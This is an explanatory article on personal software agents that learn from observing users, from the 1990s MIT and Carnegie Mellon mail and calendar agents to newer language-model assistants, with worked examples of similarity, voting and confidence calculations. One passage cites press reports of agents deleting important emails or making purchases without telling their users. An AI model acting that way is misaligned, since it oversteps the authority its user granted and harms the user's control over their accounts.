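# Personal software agents that learn by observing their users, and what observation cannot teach them

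## What is a learning personal agent, and why have it learn by observation?

A learning personal agent is software that learns one person's habits and preferences and uses them to suggest or carry out tasks for that person. Suppose someone always saves messages from a mailing list in the same folder after reading them. An agent attached to the mail program records each filing. After enough of them, it offers to file the next message, and if the user is content with the results, it can take over the filing. Nobody has written a rule about the list, and the agent has no information about what the list is for or why anyone would keep its messages. The example comes from *Learning Interface Agents* (1993), in which Maes and Kozierok described a "mail clerk" they had built at the MIT Media Lab, along with a similar agent for calendars.

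Nicholas Negroponte wrote about handing chores to agents in 1970, as did Alan Kay in 1984. Around 1990, Apple, Hewlett-Packard and Digital produced videos of humanlike computer assistants that no one then knew how to build. The prototypes that followed at MIT and Carnegie Mellon had much narrower tasks, such as learning to sort mail and to guess the details of meetings. By 1995, according to the MIT News article *Software agents can smooth users' interactions with computers*, the MIT group had an email agent that worked with the commercial mail program Eudora, and another agent that searched Usenet discussion groups for articles its user might like. *Interface agents* (Middleton, 2002) reviewed a field that had spread to web browsing, shopping and expert advice. It also described a change in the user model, the agent's stored beliefs about a person's habits, preferences, knowledge and current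 activity. Researchers wrote these models by hand in the 1980s and began to derive them from behaviour in the 1990s. *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (2006) reported on PTIME, a calendar agent inside a larger assistant called CALO. The assistants of 2026 use language models and observe far more of what their users do. *cotomi Act* (Oyamada, Takeoka and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent built at NEC that observes a person's web browsing and turns it into task boards and a wiki. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, which reads screenshots of the whole desktop and is proactive, meaning it can offer help or act without a request. Shao and colleagues still describe the problem much as Maes did in 1994, with an agent that starts with minimal prior knowledge and has to learn appropriate behaviour from its user.

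### Two ways of doing without learning

Maes and Kozierok proposed learning because they thought the existing ways of building such an agent each failed in how the agent gets its knowledge of the user.

One existing approach was to have users write rules. Object Lens, later called Oval, let people compose rules that automatically sorted incoming mail into folders. The user has to recognise that an agent could help, take the initiative to create one, spell out the instructions in an abstract language, and update them as work habits change. Maes and Kozierok judged that this required too much insight and effort from most people. The need for updates is easy to underrate. A filter written for a project in March still runs in September, when the project is over and the messages it hides have started to matter.

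The argument for learning is weaker than it looks in the mailing list example. "Put everything from this list in that folder" is a short, exact rule, and the user who writes it knows what it does. That user is probably better off than one who waits for an agent to pick up the habit. Learning is more useful for routines that people follow but can't state, such as which meeting invitations they accept, from whom, and at what hour of the day. Language models have also removed one of the four demands, since users can now give instructions in ordinary English. Users still have to spot the opportunity, act on it and do the upkeep.

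The other existing approach was for an engineer to give the agent detailed knowledge of the application and its typical users, which the agent used to work out what a user was trying to do. UCEgo, for example, helped people use the UNIX operating system. It had many facts about UNIX commands, goals of its own, and a planner that let it volunteer information or correct a misconception. Maes and Kozierok had three objections to this approach. First, building such an agent takes a huge amount of work, and little of it carries over to the next application. Second, the knowledge is fixed, so the agent cannot correct errors in it or adapt to differences between users or changes in one user's habits. Third, they doubted that anyone could supply enough knowledge for an agent always to make sense of what people do, because people are not always rational, unexpected things happen and organisations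 change.

The complaint about labour is much weaker now, because a language model already contains a great deal of general knowledge about mail, calendars and offices, and the same model serves many applications. The complaint about fit remains stronger, because general knowledge of how people handle invitations is not enough to determine how a particular user handles them.

Both approaches raise a question of trust as well as competence. According to *Agents*, a set of Brandeis University course notes on Maes's 1994 article about these systems, users who write rules have to trust their own programming, while users of an agent with built-in knowledge have to trust somebody else's and may not know its limits or how it works. Maes and Kozierok argued that an agent which starts out nearly useless and improves slowly gives its user time to form a picture of how it decides. They took this partly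 from Ben Shneiderman, a critic of autonomous agents, who held that people given a sophisticated agent ready-made would feel they had lost control.

A learning agent avoids the doubt about making sense of people because it doesn't try to. It needs only a record that the user filed a message and of what the message looked like, not an explanation of why the user filed it. This makes the agent easy to build, but it also causes most of its later problems.

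### When learning pays

Maes and Kozierok wrote that an agent can program itself under two conditions. Using the application has to involve a lot of repetitive behaviour, and that behaviour has to be very different for different users.

An agent can learn by observation only if the user behaves consistently in similar situations. If a person decides each message on its merits, and never the same way twice, the record of those decisions contains no pattern to learn, and a longer record of the same kind does not help.

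Users are required to differ because learning is worth the wait only where the developer could not have known the right behaviour in advance. If everyone deleted a certain type of automatic notice, a developer could build that behaviour in, and every copy of the program would do it correctly from the first day. A learning agent would instead need each user to demonstrate it. Maes and Kozierok accepted that the knowledge-based approach might well do better in such a case.

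By 1994 Maes had loosened the wording. According to the Brandeis notes, the repetition may occur within one user's actions or among users, and it need only be "potentially different" from one user to another. The looser wording covers cases where one person has done something too rarely to show a pattern but others have done it often.

Besides these two conditions on the user's behaviour, the agent's record must contain whatever the routine depends on. The designers of the MIT agents chose by hand which details the agents would use. For mail, these included the sender and recipients, the people copied in, the keywords in the subject line, and whether the user had read the message or replied to it. If someone files messages according to a remark a colleague made at lunch, the behaviour may be regular but will look random in the agent's record.

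### What the agent learns from

The agent learns mainly by watching what the user does over weeks or months, keeping a record and looking for recurring patterns. It also learns from feedback when the user accepts, rejects or corrects something it has suggested or done. The user can train it deliberately with made-up examples, for instance by creating a dummy message with only the sender's name filled in and dragging it to the folder where that person's mail should go. An agent can also query other people's agents about what they would do in the same situation, which Maes's group had its agents do through a shared bulletin board.

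Middleton considered observation the least intrusive of these methods but the hardest to learn from. Feedback and training produce clearer evidence, but they take work, and users are generally unwilling to put much effort into software that has not yet helped them. The practical case for observation is that it requires no extra work from users, who would handle their mail anyway.

The agent stores situation-action pairs, each linking a situation to what the user did next. A situation is the set of details the agent records about the circumstances at one moment. *A Learning Interface Agent for Scheduling Meetings* (Kozierok and Maes, 1992) describes a scheduling agent that recorded thirty-two details about the proposed meeting, any meetings that clashed with it, and the user's day and week. The action might be accepting the invitation, declining it or asking for another time. When a new invitation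 arrives, the agent can look for similar earlier situations and predict that the user will do the same again.

Each prediction comes with a confidence, the agent's estimate of how likely it is to be right. Because the agent can withhold a prediction when its confidence is low, accuracy alone is a poor measure of how useful it is. Suppose a hundred messages arrive and the agent makes predictions for forty, of which thirty-six are correct. Its accuracy is 90 per cent, but its coverage, the share of cases in which it makes a prediction, is only 40 per cent, and the user still handles the other sixty messages alone. Requiring more confidence before the agent makes a prediction usually raises accuracy and lowers coverage.

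Cold start is the early period in which the agent has seen too little of its user to be useful. It was a problem for agents in the 1990s and still affects newer ones. On the first day of a trial by Shao and colleagues, six of the ten participants got no helpful suggestions from Coco. An agent that offers help too readily has the opposite fault and produces false alarms, which are offers of help the user didn't want.

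Implicit feedback is evidence about what a user wants, taken from ordinary behaviour rather than explicit answers. In a subtle example from Maes and Kozierok, the agent lists new messages in a suggested order and the user reads them in a different one. With Coco, it includes opening a suggestion, dismissing it, or asking for help shortly after the agent stayed silent. Such evidence requires no extra effort from the user and arrives throughout the day, but it is ambiguous. Someone who dismisses a suggestion may think it is wrong, or may agree with it but be on the phone.

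### Prediction, reason and permission

An agent can predict a user's action without knowing the reason for it or being entitled to perform it.

The user who files every message from one list may be collecting material for a report, keeping her inbox empty, or following her employer's requirement to keep the correspondence. All three reasons produce the same record, so an agent trained on it would predict the next filing correctly whichever was true. But if someone on the list asks her a direct question, where the message belongs depends on her reason. It should go straight to the folder if she is keeping an archive, but stay in the inbox until she has answered if she files to clear away messages that need no attention. Her past filings do not show which is right unless they include a similar case.

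In *The Inversion Problem*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2023) illustrate the general difficulty with an imaginary "smart pantry" that learns what its owner eats and orders accordingly. The owner likes crisps too much and deliberately buys small bags, but the pantry gradually replaces them with large ones, which the owner eats. The pantry predicts eating very well but leaves the owner worse off. They argue that more data of the same kind would improve the prediction without showing what the owner wanted, because that requires some understanding of how wishes turn into behaviour. *Behavior Latticing* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar complaint about current assistants, using the example of a student who has ChatGPT do her homework. An assistant that treats this as a habit to support will keep doing the homework, and she won't learn the subject.

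An agent can often file mail without knowing the user's reasons, because mistakes are rare and moving a message back takes a second. The reasons matter more when a mistake is hard to undo, or when circumstances change and the old pattern no longer shows what to do.

Predicting a user's choice does not give an agent permission to make it. An agent may be 99 per cent sure that its user will accept an invitation, and the user may still want to be the one who accepts it. The law on human agents draws this distinction fairly sharply. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a standard summary of American law, under which an agent has authority to act if it reasonably believes, "in accordance with the principal's manifestations to the agent", that the principal wishes it to. The principal is the person whom the agent represents, and a manifestation is something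 that person says or does. An accurate forecast is not a manifestation, so it does not by itself give the agent authority. Software is not a legal agent in this sense, and Desai and Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, advise against applying the law to it directly. They use the law to specify harms to avoid and goals to meet, and it is adequate for that purpose here.

Conduct can count as a manifestation, which complicates matters because these agents watch conduct all day. Filing two hundred messages hardly amounts, on its own, to telling the agent to file the next one, since the user was dealing with her mail and may have forgotten that the agent was running. But the MIT agents had a setting for each kind of action that fixed how confident the agent must be before it acted without asking, and users could set it higher for actions that were harder to reverse. Choosing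 that setting is a manifestation, and it gives the agent its permission. Kozierok and Maes were explicit that a user could choose to delegate nothing until the agent's predictions were good enough to justify it.

Access to an account does not give an agent permission to act in it either. An agent that handles someone's mail usually holds that person's password or an equivalent, and *Artificial Id* (2026) points out that holding a credential is not enough to show that the user authorised a particular action. *Delegation Rights* (2026) proposes that authorisation be explicit, specific to a task and revocable, so that permission to do one job does not become general permission to act in the account. By that standard, a user who lets an agent file her mailing-list messages has not agreed to let it delete any of them.

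Some researchers now try to predict which actions a user would permit. *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* (Cui, Ding and Bi, 2026) responds to press reports of agents that deleted important emails or bought things without telling their users, and to the nuisance of approving every step by hand. People also differ in what they will delegate. One allows any purchase within a budget, while another insists on approving each one. The paper's model learns from the few decisions that users have already made and estimates which other actions a given user would authorise. It respects the dependencies between permissions, so it never predicts permission to place an order without permission to use the credit card. The user would then see a batch of likely permissions and approve them together, which saves some clicking. If a designer removed this approval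 step, the agent would be acting on a guess about consent. Nearly the same thing happens when a user approves the batch without reading it.

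## How do agents learn routines from email and calendar actions?

In the early 1990s, two groups built agents that learned from records of what a user did in each situation. The MIT agents stored every situation-action pair and looked up the most similar ones whenever a new message or invitation arrived. A calendar agent at Carnegie Mellon turned its record into a list of if-then rules each night and applied them during the day. Both methods are simple enough to work through by hand, so readers can see where a prediction comes from and why it is sometimes wrong.

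### Finding similar cases

The MIT method is memory-based learning, which Craig Stanfill and David Waltz introduced in 1986. The agent works only from individual past cases and forms no general statements about its user.

Most of the work is in deciding how similar two messages are. A new message may share its sender with one old message and its subject with another, so the agent has to work out which match matters more. Maes and Kozierok had the agent learn this from the record. For each feature, which is one recorded detail such as the sender, the agent calculates a number for the distance between two values and another for the feature's weight.

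The distance between two values depends on how similarly the user has treated them. *Experience with Rule Induction and k-Nearest Neighbor Methods for Interface Agents* (Payne, Edwards and Green, 1997) describes a variant of the calculation used in Magi, a mail-sorting agent built at the University of Aberdeen. For each sender, the program calculates the share of messages that received each action. To compare two senders, it squares the difference between their shares for each action and adds the squares. Suppose a user files 90 per cent of Ana's messages, 80 per cent of Ben's and 10 per cent of Carla's, and deletes the rest. The distance between Ana and Ben is 0.1² + 0.1², or 0.02, and the distance between Ana and Carla is 0.8² + 0.8², or 1.28.

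The agent treats a gardening newsletter and a tax newsletter as nearly the same if the user deletes both, because it doesn't take their subject matter into account.

The weight depends on how well a particular value has predicted the user's action. Payne and colleagues calculated it by squaring the same shares and adding them up. The sum is 1 if the user has always done the same thing with a sender's messages, and 0.25 if the user has spread them evenly over four actions. Each value of a feature therefore has its own weight. The sender's name can count heavily for a message from a mailing list and hardly at all for one from the user's manager, whose messages the user handles in many different ways. This version of the weight is unreliable when a sender has written only a few messages. A sender who has written once gets the largest possible weight, because a single action accounts for all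 of that sender's messages.

To compare two messages, the agent multiplies the distance for each feature by that feature's weight and adds the results. Fleming and Cohen (1998) gave an example in *Interactive Interface Agents as Recommender Systems*. A message arrives from David Fleming with the subject "Hockey pool". The sender has a weight of 0.90, the subject 0.88, the list of people copied in 0.08 and the date 0.01. An old message came from the same sender and also had nobody copied in, so the distances for those two features are zero. Its subject, "Habs", is at a distance of 0.98, and its date is at a distance of 0.90. The total is 0.90 × 0.01 + 0.98 × 0.88, or 0.8714. The date adds almost nothing because it has hardly ever helped to predict what the user does.

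"Habs" is a nickname for the Montreal Canadiens, a professional hockey team, so a person would probably connect the two subjects. The calculation treats them as nearly unrelated because the user has handled them differently. A language model would already have the connection from its training, but it would still have to learn whether this user cares about it when filing.

### The vote and the confidence

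Once the agent has all the distances, it takes a small number of the closest cases, five in the MIT calendar experiment. Each case counts as a vote for the action the user took in it, weighted by 1 divided by its distance, so a case half as far away counts twice as much. The agent adds up the weighted votes for each action and predicts the one with the highest total.

Suppose the user filed four of the five nearest messages and deleted the other one.

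| Action taken | Distance from the new message | Vote (1 ÷ distance) |
|---|---|---|
| Filed | 0.2 | 5 |
| Filed | 0.25 | 4 |
| Filed | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Filed | 0.5 | 2 |
| Deleted | 0.8 | 1.25 |

Filing scores 5 + 4 + 2.5 + 2 = 13.5 and deleting scores 1.25, so the agent predicts that the user will file the message.

The agent then computes its confidence separately from the scores:

confidence = (1 − (a ÷ A) ÷ (b ÷ B)) × (n ÷ m)

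Here *m* is the number of nearest cases the agent looks up, and *n* is the number of those within a fixed maximum distance (12 in the calendar agent). Of these *n* cases, *A* have the predicted action and *B* have any other action. The distance to the nearest case with the predicted action is *a*, and the distance to the nearest case with any other action is *b*.

In the example, *a* ÷ *A* is 0.2 ÷ 4, or 0.05, and *b* ÷ *B* is 0.8 ÷ 1, or 0.8. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.0625, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.9375. All five cases are close enough to count, so the last term is 5 ÷ 5, or 1, and the confidence is 0.9375.

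Two details in Kozierok and Maes's printed definitions must be slips. They define *B* as "the minimum of 1 or" the number of rival cases, but they must mean whichever is larger, because the formula would otherwise divide by zero when no rival is close enough to count. They also reverse the condition for a negative result, which occurs when *a* ÷ *A* is larger than *b* ÷ *B*. When the result is negative, usually because the nearest cases include several different actions, the agent sets the confidence to zero.

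The last term keeps a new agent's confidence low. If the agent's memory holds only one case, there is no competing case to compare it with, so the agent sets the part of the formula in the outer brackets to 1. But only one of the five places is filled, so the confidence is 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2.

The formula handles poor matches less well. If every distance in the worked example were ten times as large, the votes would shrink to a tenth of their size, but the confidence would stay at 0.9375 because it depends on the ratio of the distances. The maximum distance is the only safeguard against five mediocre matches that happen to agree. The 0.9375 is also not a probability, because the calculation doesn't take into account how often predictions at that level have been right. Kozierok and Maes planned to show users a graph of past predictions, with the confidence and outcome of each, to help them judge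 how reliable a given confidence level was before they set the thresholds for suggesting and acting.

The hockey message shows how the formula behaves when the evidence conflicts. Of the four nearest old messages, the user had filed two from David Fleming in the David folder, at distances of 0.8714 and 0.8892, and two with the subject "Hockey pool" in the Hockey folder, at 0.9086 and 0.9090. The David folder scores slightly higher, 2.272 against 2.201, and the confidence formula gives about 0.04. According to Fleming and Cohen, an MIT agent would probably do nothing, and the user would have to notice that it had done nothing. They wanted the agent to ask. That seems right here, since the agent has learned both routines correctly and lacks only a decision about which takes priority, which more messages from David about other things would not supply.

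### Keeping the memory current

The distances and weights come from the whole record, so they change as it grows. Recomputing them is slow because doubling the number of stored cases roughly quadruples the work, though it only doubles the time a single prediction takes. Kozierok and Maes proposed recomputing them once a day, preferably overnight. They wrote that this meant the agent could not learn from the user's actions until the next day. Maes and Kozierok described a better arrangement, in which new cases are added to the memory at once and only the weights are updated overnight.

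When its memory reached the maximum size, the agent also deleted the oldest case to make room for the newest. This kept predictions fast and removed records of habits the user might have dropped. It is a crude method, because a user who handles mail differently during exams will do so again next term, when the agent may already have deleted the relevant cases. Kozierok and Maes wanted to test fading old cases gradually instead of deleting them all at once.

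They also expected trouble with some of the features. The Stanfill and Waltz method works best when a feature has few possible values, but the number of hours already booked in a week can take many, so the designers divided such numbers into ranges by hand. Other features mattered only in combination. For instance, details of a clashing meeting are relevant only when there is a clash, and the method could not detect this.

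The calendar agent stored ratings of how important other people were to the user, and how relevant certain topics were, in a second kind of memory. All the ratings started out neutral. The agent included them in its description of each situation, so the description of an invitation included the sender's importance. When the agent predicted wrongly, it showed the user its reasoning and asked whether it had given a person or topic too much or too little importance. For example, if it expected the user to decline a meeting, but the user accepted and gave the organizer as the reason, the organizer's rating went up.

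The size of the change depended on how far the predicted response was from the actual one. Moving an existing meeting to make room for a new one counted as very positive, accepting as moderately positive, asking for another time as moderately negative, and declining as very negative. This departed slightly from pure observation because the user supplied part of a reason for the action, though only in terms the designers had provided.

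### Seven agents and no real users

Kozierok and Maes tested the calendar agent on simulated data so they could cover several months of scheduling in a short time. They invented a group of a professor, her director and six students, most of them based on real people. They gave each person a timetable, preferred meeting times and reasons to meet certain others. They then made up a series of meeting requests, chose responses to fit each character, and fed both to the agents.

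They reported results for seven agents, leaving out each agent's first five predictions as essentially random. Wrong predictions became much rarer over time. Confidence in correct predictions began to rise while confidence in wrong ones stayed low, so a user could have set a threshold that accepted most correct predictions and rejected most wrong ones. Two agents had users with especially complex and idiosyncratic habits. A third agent's user also had unusual preferences but disliked regular weekly meetings, and so received many separate, fairly similar requests. Accurate prediction was easier for that agent because it had more similar cases to compare.

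The researchers put the regularity in themselves, so the test shows that the method can recover existing patterns but not how regular real people are. Maes and Kozierok expected the inconsistencies of real users to slow the agents down, but thought the method would still work. Lashkari, Metral and Maes (1994) soon provided a little evidence from real mail. In *Collaborative Interface Agents*, they replayed about a hundred messages and found that an agent working alone needed roughly 40 examples before it consistently had suggestions to make, even with the threshold for suggesting set as low as 0.1.

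Kozierok and Maes also had the agents use their predictions to schedule group meetings. Each agent predicted how its user would respond to an invitation for each possible time and converted the prediction into a rating from 0 to 100. The agent calling the meeting multiplied each person's rating by that person's importance, which was the sum of the importance ratings that the other people's agents gave that person. It then chose the time with the highest total. In two trials, the agents found times that everyone could accept. The time chosen in the second trial was less convenient for two people, but a manual check found nothing better.

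Importance ratings could run from −100 to +100, so a person's total could be negative. A time that suited such a person would then score lower because it suited them. This shows how a number learned for one purpose, in this case explaining why a user accepts invitations, can produce strange results when a program uses it for another.

### Keeping cases or making rules

Maes and Kozierok gave two reasons for keeping individual cases instead of summarising them as rules. A summary discards details that may matter for the next message. Cases also make good explanations, because the agent can point to earlier messages that the user filed, without using technical language.

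Fleming and Cohen disagreed on the second point. They thought an explicit rule helped users understand and control the agent better, since they could inspect the rule at any time. They wanted a separate store of firm rules that the agent would check before it looked at any old cases. An agent with a rule to delete everything with the subject "Make money fast" doesn't need to search its memory for similar messages. Users can look at an old case to understand why the agent made a particular suggestion, and at a rule to find out what it will do next week.

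Payne and colleagues compared how accurately two methods in Magi predicted the right mailbox for a message, using 408 messages that belonged in twelve mailboxes. CN2, a program that learns if-then rules, averaged 65 per cent accuracy. Their version of the nearest-neighbour method, the family that memory-based learning belongs to, averaged 57 per cent.

Accuracy varied widely between mailboxes, which the averages don't show. Both methods were almost perfect on two mailboxes of digests, the bundled issues of a mailing list, where the sender and subject lines hardly varied. One of these contained only 27 messages. On a smaller digest mailbox, the rules still did well but the nearest-neighbour method did badly. Payne and colleagues attributed this to the method's use of a vote among the ten nearest messages, since a small mailbox may not contain enough messages of the right kind to outweigh the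 others. In mailboxes with varied senders and subjects, CN2 kept adding rules as messages accumulated, which suggests that it found few features common to them all.

The eight-point gap is partly a result of choosing ten neighbours, and it comes from one collection of mail. It still shows that keeping every detail does not guarantee better predictions. A rule can ignore irrelevant details, whereas a nearest-neighbour method can only give them low weights. However, tests with CN2 took 30 to 40 times as long as tests with the nearest-neighbour method. New examples also had no effect on CN2's predictions until the program next rebuilt its rules, while the nearest-neighbour method could use them immediately.

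### Carnegie Mellon's Calendar Apprentice

The longest early trial of a rule-learning agent took place at Carnegie Mellon. *Experience with a Learning Personal Assistant* (Mitchell, Caruana and colleagues, 1994) describes the agent, called the Calendar Apprentice (CAP), and draws on about five user-years of use. CAP predicted details of the meetings its user was entering in a calendar, such as their length and location, whereas the MIT agent predicted how its user would respond to an invitation. CAP suggested a value for each detail, and the user accepted it or typed another.

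Each meeting in the calendar thus became a training example. The input was details such as who was coming and what kind of event it was, and the correct answer was the value the user settled on. CAP got these labelled examples without extra work from the user. The labels were imperfect, since someone who doesn't much mind whether a meeting lasts 30 minutes or an hour may accept CAP's suggestion, which CAP would then count as evidence of a preference.

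Every night CAP learned from scratch using the latest 180 meetings. It began by building decision trees. A decision tree is a sequence of questions in which each answer determines either the next question or the final prediction. To predict a meeting's length, the program finds the question that best separates long meetings from short ones, perhaps whether there is more than one attendee. It divides the meetings by their answers, then repeats the process within each group.

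CAP then converted the trees to rules. Each path from the first question to a prediction becomes one rule, with the answers along the way as its conditions. One of the rules CAP learned came to this:

*If the meeting has a single attendee, who is a graduate student, and whose sponsor is Mitchell, then it will last 60 minutes.*

CAP could learn this rule only because it had information about people's positions and sponsors as well as meetings. The rule also applies to a student who has just joined the group and has never met Mitchell, an advantage over a rule that lists students by name.

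Trees built from 180 meetings tend to contain too many questions. After three or four divisions, a group may contain only a couple of meetings, and almost any question will appear to separate them. CAP therefore pruned its rules by removing conditions that did not make them more accurate. If the rule about graduate students had also required the meeting to be on a Tuesday, but was just as accurate without that condition, CAP would drop the condition. The rule would then cover more meetings.

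Finally, CAP ranked the rules by how often each had predicted correctly and used the highest-ranked rule that fitted the meeting. Maes and Kozierok at MIT compared their agent with an earlier version of CAP and said theirs had the advantage of estimating the quality of each suggestion. A rule's record also provides such an estimate, which partly answers their criticism. The record is easier to interpret than the MIT agent's confidence because it is a count of successes and failures.

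According to Kozierok and Maes, the Carnegie Mellon group's early results showed that scheduling assistants that learned often outperformed hand-coded ones. But whether an agent is good enough to use depends on what happens when it predicts wrongly. An agent that fills in half the blanks in a form correctly saves some typing, because the user can easily replace a wrong value, but the same accuracy would cause serious trouble in an agent that booked rooms and sent out invitations.

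### Trading coverage for accuracy

Because CAP ranked its rules, it could use only the highest-ranked ones and make no prediction when none of those applied.

Suppose an agent has learned 52 rules. The best rule covers 33 per cent of the meetings and is right about 95 per cent of the time. All 52 together cover nearly all the meetings but are right only 67 per cent of the time.

Out of a hundred meetings, the top rule makes predictions for 33 and gets about 31 right. The full list makes predictions for nearly all of them and gets about 67 right. The other 51 rules add about 36 correct predictions and about 31 wrong ones, so they are right little more than half the time on the meetings that only they cover. The 67 per cent average overstates the accuracy of this extra coverage because it includes the top rule's successes.

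Which setting is better depends on how much time a mistake wastes compared with how much a correct prediction saves. If replacing a wrong value takes no longer than filling in a blank, the user loses nothing by using all 52 rules. If a mistake wastes five times as much time as a correct prediction saves, the top rule alone is much better. Measured in units of the time one correct prediction saves, its 31 successes and two mistakes give a net gain of about 21, while the full list's 67 successes and about 33 mistakes give a net loss of nearly 100.

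However, high accuracy at low coverage can make an agent seem more useful than it is. The meetings that one rule can predict almost perfectly are likely to be very routine, and the user may have needed the least help with those.

### Learning faster than habits change

CAP's accuracy dipped at semester boundaries, when people's courses, seminars and free hours at a university all change together. Rules that had worked in December were wrong in January, and CAP couldn't learn the new pattern until enough examples of it had built up in the record.

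An agent must therefore learn a habit in less time than the habit lasts. If a routine occurs twice a week and the agent needs ten instances to learn it, learning takes five weeks. If the routine lasts for a fifteen-week semester, the agent can be useful for the remaining ten weeks. If the routine belongs to a project that ends after a month, the agent doesn't learn it in time and may start making suggestions just as the project ends. A monthly routine would take ten months to learn, so learning it this way is worthwhile only if the routine is very stable.

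An agent that learns only from recent meetings adapts faster if it uses fewer of them, but it then has less evidence of what is routine. CAP used the latest 180 meetings. For someone with fifteen meetings a week, that is twelve weeks of history, so six weeks into a new semester, half the examples still come from before it began. With a window of 60 meetings, all the examples would come from the new semester after four weeks, but the agent would have a third as many and would mistake more coincidences for routines. Someone with five meetings a week would need 36 weeks to fill the original window, which is longer than two semesters.

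Habits also change at different speeds. Kozierok and Maes pointed out that a university timetable frequently changes a person's preferred hours, while more general preferences are less likely to change. A professor's dislike of early meetings may last for decades, although her office hour moves every term. An agent that discards everything older than a certain date can keep up with the office hour, but it loses evidence about the dislike of early meetings. Kozierok and Maes suggested letting users tell the agent that certain parts of their recent behaviour would soon be a poor guide. This takes a few seconds at the start of a semester and could prevent weeks of wrong predictions, because the user knows about the change before the agent can observe any new behaviour.

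### Blum's reanalysis

CAP may have predicted wrongly because its users were hard to predict or because decision trees were a poor way to predict them. Avrim Blum (1997) tested the second possibility in *Empirical Support for Winnow and Weighted-Majority Algorithms* by running other learning methods on the calendar data. These methods were faster and more accurate than CAP's decision trees.

Both of Blum's methods combine many very simple predictors. One might use only the type of event and the attendee's position, and predict whatever the user chose the last few times that combination occurred. Most of these predictors are useless on their own. The program takes a weighted vote among them and adjusts the weights according to what the user does, so predictors that keep failing soon have little influence. In Winnow, a predictor can also abstain when its combination does not occur, which leaves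 its weight unchanged.

This arrangement suits a calendar because a meeting has many recorded details, only a few of which affect any one decision, and Winnow works well even when most predictors are irrelevant. In theory, the number of mistakes it makes grows only slowly as irrelevant predictors are added. Winnow also adjusts after each meeting instead of rebuilding its rules every night from a fixed window of past meetings. When a semester ends, predictors that relied on the old timetable start to fail and lose influence, while those based on more lasting patterns keep it. Blum examined this kind of change, which researchers call concept drift, and also showed how Winnow could make fewer predictions in exchange for greater accuracy.

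The comparison was fair in an important respect, since the methods worked from the same users' meetings. The record may even have favoured CAP, because people who accepted its suggestions without much thought would have made its predictions come true. Blum's result therefore means that some of CAP's errors came from its learning method. Even a very good method might not have removed them all, because the room a user picked depended partly on which rooms were free, and CAP had no record of that.

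## What can an agent infer from what a person reads?

A browser's log shows that a page was on the screen, and the scrolling and clicks suggest how much attention the person paid to it. A reading agent has to predict which other pages the person would find interesting, but the log doesn't record interest, so the agent must guess it from exposure and attention. Later reading may not reveal a wrong guess, because people read plenty of things that don't interest them. Mistakes are easier to detect when an agent predicts how someone will file a message or whether they will accept an invitation, because the log records those actions and each new one tests the agent's last prediction.

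### Letizia

Henry Lieberman's Letizia, built at the MIT Media Lab in 1995, guessed people's interests entirely from their browsing. *Autonomous Interface Agents* (Lieberman, 1997) describes a later version that ran alongside the Netscape browser and showed its recommendations in a separate window.

Letizia records the address of each page the user opens and extracts keywords from the text. It scores a word by how often it occurs on the page and how rare it is elsewhere. In the usual formula, the score is the number of occurrences multiplied by log(*N* ÷ *n*), where *N* is the number of pages in the collection and *n* is the number that contain the word. Suppose "jazz" occurs 8 times on a page and appears on 10 pages out of 1,000. With logarithms to base 10, its score is 8 × 2, or 16. If "music" occurs 12 times but appears on 500 of the pages, it scores only about 3.6. A word found on every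 page scores zero. Lieberman called the method quick but not very reliable, and meant to replace it with a better one.

The keywords accumulate in a profile that Letizia can keep between sessions. While the user reads, Letizia fetches the pages one link away from the current page, then those two links away, and so on, and compares each with the profile. When the user moves to another page, the search restarts from there. Lieberman estimated that people typically spend two or three minutes on a page, which keeps the search from spreading too far. He thought browsers encouraged people to follow one chain of links deeper and deeper and miss better pages a click or two to the side.

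Lieberman used his own browsing as an example. He often read pages about jazz and about France, where he had once lived. If he then opened a calendar of events in Boston, Letizia could find the announcement of a French jazz festival a couple of links away and show it to him.

Letizia only makes suggestions, and the user can ignore its window, so a poor suggestion does little harm. Letizia can make new suggestions when the user opens the next page. Lieberman reported no tests with users, so the paper explains how the agent worked but gives no evidence of how often people liked its suggestions.

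Letizia also needed rules for inferring interest from behaviour. Baeza-Yates and Ribeiro-Neto (1999) explain the 1995 version's rules in *Modern Information Retrieval*. Bookmarking a page was strong evidence of interest in its keywords, while skipping a link was evidence against interest in the linked page. Following a link could be evidence for or against interest, depending on how long the user stayed and, if they left quickly, whether they came back. Lieberman's patent on the method adds that reading time should be measured relative to the document's length, and that following many links from a page is another sign of its importance.

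Bookmarks, skipped links and reading time differ in how reliably they show a person's interests. People bookmark pages deliberately, but they may skip a link because they didn't notice it or already know what it leads to. Reading time is ambiguous too, but an agent can measure it for every page, whereas most people bookmark very few.

### Newt and its evolving profiles

Another program from the same laboratory, Newt, asked its users what they liked. *A Learning Approach to Personalized Information Filtering* (Sheth, 1994) describes how it selected articles from Usenet's discussion and news groups. Each profile contained weighted lists of newsgroups, authors, places and keywords. Newt looked for articles that resembled a profile, and users marked the results as good or bad.

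When a user marked an article as good, Newt multiplied the weight of each term in the article by a fixed learning rate and added the result to the term's weight in the profile. With a learning rate of 0.1, an article in which "economy" had a weight of 0.6 would add 0.06 to that word's weight in the profile. A bad mark subtracted the same amount. Newt applied each mark to everything about the article, so someone who liked a report on the Chinese economy because of its author would also get more articles about China. Users could avoid this by marking only the author or a passage of text, but that took more effort.

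Newt kept a population of profiles for each broad interest. The user's marks also raised or lowered a profile's fitness, a running score of how well it had served the user. From time to time, Newt replaced the least fit profiles with variants of the fittest, made by combining parts of two profiles or altering one at random. The random changes led it to search newsgroups the user might never have read. This counters the tendency of any agent that learns from past reading to recommend more of the same.

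In *Evolving agents for personalized information filtering*, Sheth and Maes (1993) reported experiments in which the evolving population improved recall, the share of relevant articles that the program found. They attributed the gains in precision, the share of selected articles that were relevant, to learning from feedback.

Sheth also gave Newt to nine volunteers for two weeks and reported results for the six who used it on more than half the days. Newt's selections improved steadily for three of the six and somewhat for another, while the other two showed no clear pattern. The software crashed repeatedly and lost some data, so the trial is weak evidence either way. Some volunteers forgot to mark articles they had read and liked. Reading time would have given Newt some evidence about those articles, if it does reflect interest.

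### Tests of reading time

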